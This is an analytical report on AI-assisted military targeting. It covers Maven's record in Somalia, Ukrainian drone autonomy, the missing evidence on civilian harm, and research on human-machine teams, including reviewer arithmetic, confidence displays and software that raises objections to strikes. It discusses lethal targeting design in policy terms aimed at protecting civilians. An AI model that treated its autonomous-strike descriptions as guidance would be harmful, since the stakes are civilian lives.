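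The counts are also uncertain. An article on Hiiraan Online praises the Airwars data but warns that its broad criteria risk attributing other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians in the country since 2007, counting only the better-documented reports. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four years, so it probably includes weaker reports too. The US military had confirmed only five deaths.

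The comparison shows that civilian deaths did not visibly fall after Maven arrived. This counts against the claim that AI protects civilians whatever else an army does. But the comparison does not show that Maven made things worse or failed to help. If the looser rules had tripled the number of wrong strikes and Maven had prevented half of them, the total would still have risen.

Katrina Manson reports that the first models' accuracy sometimes fell below 10% in unfamiliar terrain, although developers had trained them on footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson wrote that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If so, the military tried out the software where it had less to lose from errors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its main purpose was to protect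 civilians.

Asked about the findings, Palantir said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somalia figures would not reflect any improvement since 2019, but the company's statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, includes no later figures to show one.

### Why Ukrainian developers limit automatic targeting

Ukrainian drone makers have a strong incentive to let software choose targets, because Russian jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot. But Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because "they are all still camouflaged". He said an operator always orders the final attack, to keep civilians from being hit. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to her said the same about the final decision.

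Matviyuk wants people to do less and less of the drone operator's job. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets in the open, but objects mainly that it does not yet work well enough against an enemy who hides.

CSIS is more optimistic and reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both views could be right about different software and different kinds of camouflage. CSIS adds that developers have to keep supplying new data as the enemy changes its methods, so a model that works against current camouflage may fail when the camouflage changes.

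The improvement in successful drone attacks that CSIS reports also came from navigation. A drone that flies itself the last kilometre to a truck its pilot has chosen is more likely to hit the truck, but the software does not determine whether the truck is a lawful target. Ukrainian developers are thus using AI most freely to help drones hit chosen targets, where the evidence that it works is strongest, and leaving more of the identification to people.

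One reported exception is a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about 2024, which dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* summarises from a New Scientist account. Ten drones flew three to five kilometres and then searched for targets by themselves. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of Aero Center, said the drones killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such systems.

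"Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. By that description, the important identification happened before launch, when somebody decided that the area contained only enemies. That assumption may be reasonable for a stretch of front line that civilians left long ago, but a family that stayed behind would have had no protection. Kokhanovskyy said the project had not progressed because of existing restrictions. Industry sources told New Scientist that the government forbids AI from carrying out the final stage of attacks on people.

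### No study shows that AI has reduced civilian harm

No government or independent researcher appears to have published a study finding that AI reduced civilian harm in a war. benvanroo expects that it would, but complains that the people who run targeting have published nothing comparable to Waymo's safety data. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The lack of a study is not evidence that AI fails to protect civilians, because armed forces keep most of the necessary data secret and may not even collect it.

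One death in Iraq shows that even basic information about AI's role in a strike can be missing. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior Central Command official said that Maven had helped to identify them. A strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the targeting had used AI, then said the military could not tell whether it had.

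Jessica Dorsey, quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, concludes that the military cannot trace the intelligence that led it to select the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets. Without that information, nobody can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Even a record that Maven had found the car would not show whether Maven was wrong, because the car may have been the right target and al-Rawi a bystander.

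benvanroo proposes giving analysts old target files with and without help from a language model, then comparing how often each group notices stale records or civilians. An independent institute could do this without waiting for another war. The study would need files whose true answers investigators have since established, including some famous mistakes, or it would reward the model for agreeing with old errors. It would also test only identification. To learn whether civilians are safer overall, researchers would need to know which strikes used AI, how many strikes there were and whom they killed.

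Those answers are now hard to find in Somalia because in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and its assessments of possible civilian harm. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there in 2026 by 3 December.

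## When people and machines together do better than either alone

Armed forces often describe a person and a program as a team in which the program supplies speed and the person supplies judgement. Such a team could make good decisions even if the program is mediocre and the person is tired, but it could also make worse decisions than the program alone. The outcome depends on how many of the program's mistakes the person corrects and how many new ones the person adds, and researchers can count both.

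### Teaming and complementarity

Britain's Ministry of Defence seeks military advantage from teams that combine people with AI and robots, according to its concept note *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)*. Bode writes that the ministry wants to give people and machines the tasks each does best. She also quotes a US Army official who hopes for formations "more capable than the sum of either the human or robotic elements". The US Air Force uses the term "teaming" more narrowly. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes it as giving AI the heavy data processing so that operators can make faster and smarter decisions.

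Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and software share a task, with the aim of making up for each other's weaknesses. The term also applies to badly designed teams, which may not achieve that aim.

A pair made up of a person and a machine shows complementarity when it performs better than either does alone. To test for this, researchers need scores for the person, the machine and the pair on the same task. Military writers sometimes set a different goal. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of defence research, Patel, Boardman and colleagues want teams that outperform adversaries. An army could achieve that without complementarity if its enemy made worse decisions.

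Adding a person does not by itself make targeting more accurate. If an officer approves every proposal, the pair is only as accurate as the software alone.

Working with a machine may also change how people behave. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), some groups believed one member was an AI, but a human expert was secretly controlling it. These groups did significantly worse than all-human groups, and the gap widened as the task became harder. The expert may have communicated less naturally while posing as a machine, so the belief may not explain the whole gap.

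### The arithmetic of one reviewer

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer then overturns a share *w* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The pair is right with probability

*P* = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers that she corrects. The pair beats the software if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which means that

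*w* < *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*

If the software is right 90% of the time and a human reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, the two together are more accurate than the software alone only if she wrongly overrides less than about 5.6% of its correct answers (0.5 × 0.1 / 0.9).

Suppose software classifies 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. One analyst reviews its answers, correcting 50 of the 100 mistakes but overturning 27 of the right answers (3%), so the pair gets 923 right. A second analyst also corrects 50 mistakes but overturns 90 right answers (10%), so that pair gets 860 right. The two analysts catch errors equally well, but the second pair does worse than the software alone. If the second analyst would have got 800 right without the software, her pair would still look like a success in a test that compared it only with her unaided work.

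As the software gets more accurate, a reviewer must wrongly overrule it less often if the two together are to do better than the software alone. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that she corrects half of the software's mistakes.

| Software's accuracy | Largest share of right answers she can overturn without doing harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 97% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

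The formula assumes there are only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong one produces the right one. It also assumes that *a*, *c* and *w* are the same in use as in the test, although *c* may fall as software improves and reviewers relax.

Finally, the formula counts all mistakes equally, which suits an image-sorting exercise better than a strike. Suppose the 1,000 items are proposed targets, 900 of them valid, and that attacking a wrong one is nine times as bad as missing a valid one. The second analyst stops 50 wrong strikes but also rejects 90 valid targets, so she prevents 450 units of harm and causes 90. If she stopped the same 50 wrong strikes, she would still reduce total harm as long as she rejected fewer than half of the valid targets. A reviewer can therefore lower the accuracy of the pair and still be a good safeguard, provided the commander is willing to lose those valid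 targets.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024).

The results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people and software together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

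The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

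By the formula, the reviewers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes in the bird task (0.17 / 0.27 ≈ 0.63). In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A weaker AI also leaves reviewers more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to spoil.

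These experiments resemble targeting in one important way, because a person made the final decision after receiving input from AI in more than 95% of the arrangements. But the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the results varied so widely that the average poorly predicts how any particular system will perform. AI has also improved since 2023, so if the pattern holds, a human reviewer now lowers the score on more tasks.

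The type of task also mattered. Combining people and machines was associated with losses when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It was associated with a gain when the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though this gain could be due to chance. Approving a target is a choice from fixed options, while drafting a plan of attack is closer to open-ended creation.

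Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the average is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 trials. Only ten studies gave participants the right answer after each case. The combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the person or machine alone when participants got this feedback (*g* = 0.12), and worse when they didn't (*g* = −0.17).

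The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. People who never learn whether an explanation was right may just find it persuasive. But no study had assigned feedback at random, and the two estimated gains could both be zero, so the evidence for feedback is only suggestive.

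Berger and colleagues add that late or unreliable feedback helps little. This is a serious limit in targeting, where strike assessments may repeat the original mistake, but not in training exercises, where the correct answers are known.

### Military experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second, in summer 2025, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and it produced recommendations in under ten seconds. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that the software took about eight seconds where operators took 16 minutes,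 but some of its plans would not have worked. It might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

In the third experiment, 97% of the best software's plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best program with ordinary human performance. The simulation could not fully include weather, which staff had to add by hand, so we may learn little from the 97% figure about the kind of mistake Claude had described.

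The official accounts do not compare the accuracy of the software alone with that of a crew using it on the same problems. The latest DASH experiment compared runs with and without the vendors' tools, but the Air Force's account gives no accuracy figures. The series is good evidence that software speeds up planning, but it does not show that a crew and software together do better than either alone. The Air Force could test this by scoring the software's plans before and after the crew edits them.

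*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit the formula. The team, which included a researcher from Britain's defence laboratory, had people watch drone footage in virtual reality while an AI gave cues, some of them wrong. In poor light, individuals were right 84.5% of the time overall but only 43.5% when the cue was wrong.

The published results for teams imply that about 83% of the cues were correct. If so, individuals overturned about 7% of the correct cues, just under the formula's limit of 9% for this case. They were therefore only slightly more accurate than someone who always followed the cue.

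### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who has to record her own answer before seeing the software's cannot simply copy it, and the two answers can then be compared. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on a face-matching task fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites two earlier studies in which answering first made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but calls that evidence preliminary.

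Judging before hearing the machine's advice does not help much if the reviewer then abandons her answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which people identified a threat and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20% after they heard it. People whose first answer was wrong were more willing to change it than people whose first answer was right, which limited the loss somewhat. The West Point cadets also answered first, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

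These results favour a stricter version, in which the software locks the first reviewer's answer so that they cannot change it to match the AI's, and sends any disagreement to another person. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent human and AI judgements by a statistical rule reliably produces better results than either alone, whereas showing a person the AI's answer does not.

Requiring people to click "agree" or "disagree" on an AI's advice may increase their trust in a poor system. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed 192 people, including 43 students at a military graduate school, pictures that an AI had annotated. Some had to agree or disagree with the AI, while others only acknowledged its advice. Those who had to agree or disagree were afterwards more willing to delegate the task to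 AI, even though the AI was right only 48% of the time. The experiment measured willingness to delegate rather than accuracy.

The main drawback of an unaided first look is the time it takes. If each look takes two minutes, 1,000 proposed targets need about 33 hours, or 100 minutes from each of 20 reviewers. That is feasible for checking proposals, but people could not do the original search through thousands of hours of video this way. The software is useful for that search because nobody has looked at the video.

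### A second check that uses different data

When several reviewers see the same misleading cue, adding reviewers can make the group's decision less accurate. If most individuals are wrong, a larger group's majority vote is more likely to be wrong. In the drone experiment, majority votes by eight people were right 42.6% of the time when the cue was wrong, compared with 46.5% for pairs. When the cue was right, the groups of eight were right 99% of the time.

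Baker and colleagues also used a signal that was less affected by the cue. They recorded participants' brain activity before each response and trained software to estimate from it how reliable the response would be. Weighting the votes of eight people by these estimates raised accuracy from 42.6% to 68.3% when the cues were wrong. The researchers calculated this afterwards from recordings, and militaries are unlikely to fit every target analyst with electrodes soon. But the result shows how much a source less dependent on the cue can add, even if it is not very accurate by itself.

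Combining different readers can help even when they all have the same data. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models did better than either doctors or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But no group could have discovered that a written case was itself false. Similarly, a second check on an outdated target record needs a new image or a public map.

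New images require satellite or drone time, which is scarce in the first days of a war. Public maps are much easier to obtain, though they too can be wrong or out of date. A commander who can't get new images for every target could reserve them for buildings and use the older files for runways.

### Blocking a strike when the record is old

Software can warn a user that a target's record is old, or it can block the target until someone has examined newer evidence. No published experiment appears to have compared these two designs in targeting. The argument for blocking is that people ignore frequent warnings, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

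Research on other alarms supports this. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which people responded less readily to alerts from a system that gave many false alarms. In another experiment they cite, mistakes on easy targets reduced people's trust in an aid even when it was perfect on difficult ones. Most old records are probably still correct, so a warning based only on a record's age will usually look like a false alarm.

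A block works even if the user is tired of warnings, but it takes staff time and may make the attack less of a surprise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 records are too old and staff need 15 minutes to review each one against a new image. That is 75 hours of work, or a little under four hours for a staff of 20. Planners could do most of it before the first strike and attack the other 700 targets in the meantime.

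The block would have to depend on the date of the evidence rather than a "last reviewed" date, which staff under pressure could reset without looking at anything. It would also need an emergency override that records which officer used it and why. Without one, commanders would probably send urgent targets through another program. The block would not protect people near an emerging target, because such a target has no old record.

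### Showing how sure the software is

A confidence score is useful if it is lower when the software is wrong. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, the software alone gets 900 right, and the analyst corrects half of the mistakes she sees but overturns 10% of the right answers. If she reviews everything, the total falls to 860. If she reviews only the 200 answers with the lowest scores, and these include 80 of the 100 mistakes, she corrects 40 mistakes and overturns 12 of the 120 right answers, so the total rises to 928. If the scores were unrelated to whether the answers were right, those 200 answers would include only about 20 mistakes. She would correct about ten and overturn about 18 right answers, and the total would fall to about 892.

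*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests whether people make better decisions when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants judged which colour of dot was most common on a screen, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Four versions of the AI were equally accurate, at 66%, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones to different degrees, from no better than chance to almost perfectly. The researchers included a fifth version that was only 55% accurate but whose confidence separated them almost perfectly, because their model predicted that a less accurate adviser could sometimes be more helpful. They concluded that confidence of this kind improves people's decisions.

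Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, showing people an AI system's confidence had no significant benefit. The two findings are compatible if many of the displays in their sample were uninformative or if participants had no chance to learn what the scores meant. A misleading display, like that of the experimental Air Force system whose stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy, may do harm.

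A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the reviewer is right. When the cues were wrong, participants in the drone experiment who reported very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time. Smith and colleagues had 36 active-duty personnel search sonar images for threats while staying awake for more than 24 hours. With software highlighting possible targets, their detection accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. The study didn't test tired operators without the software, so it can't show that the highlighting kept their accuracy steady.

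Showing a score takes little effort, but developers have to check the score against new data whenever the terrain or the model changes. If the items are targets, there is a legal duty to verify them, so commanders cannot use the score to skip the other 800 checks, but they can use it to decide which checks get an hour and which get ten minutes.

### Dividing the work

People and software can also do different parts of a task, with neither checking the other's answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images are easy and 200 are hard. Software is right on 99% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, while an analyst is right on 95% of the easy images and 85% of the hard ones. Alone, the software gets 912 right and the analyst gets 930. If the software takes the easy images and the analyst takes the hard ones, they get 962 right, and the analyst looks at only a fifth of the images.

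This is complementarity in theory, but someone has to recognise the hard images beforehand. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues examined had divided the task in advance. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

Bode criticises the assumption that people and machines have fixed strengths. Giving a machine part of a job also changes the part left to the person, who may become bored or lose the skill to step in. An analyst who sees only difficult images may forget what ordinary ones look like. Commanders could mix some easy images back in, but this would save less time.

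In Ukraine, pilots choose a target and software flies the drone to it. This division of labor is clear, and the gain in hits is large. Software could also compare every entry in the target records with recent images and public maps, and people could examine the contradictions. But people might then never look at a building for which the software finds no contradiction. Analysts would need to check a random sample of those buildings too, to learn how many changed buildings the software misses.

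### Software that looks for reasons against a strike

Most targeting software searches for things to attack. A second program could search for reasons to reject each proposed target, such as a school marked on a public map or a playground in a new image. Palantir's additions to Maven after the Minab strike do something like this.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people would listen to advice not to shoot. In the *Overtrust* experiments, participants were more willing to reverse an identification of an enemy than an identification of a civilian. Advice not to shoot may therefore influence people more than advice to shoot, even when it is wrong. Random objections would also have led participants to spare real enemies.

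Whether such a program is practical depends on how many false objections it raises. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and the program objects to 15 of them. If it also objects to 5% of the 980 valid targets, staff have 64 objections to examine, and about one in four is justified. At half an hour each, that takes 32 hours. If it objects to 30% of the valid targets, there are 309 objections, only one in 20 is justified, and examining them takes about 155 hours. Staff would then have good reason to stop reading them. Language models pose a particular risk because a model instructed to find objections may produce plausible ones for almost any target.

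Five of the wrong targets would still pass without an objection. If reviewers treated the lack of an objection as clearance, they might approve those five more readily than before. Suppose they used to catch three of the five and now catch none. Even if staff uphold every justified objection, the program would then reduce wrong strikes by 12 instead of 15, and by fewer if reviewers had already been catching some of the other 15.
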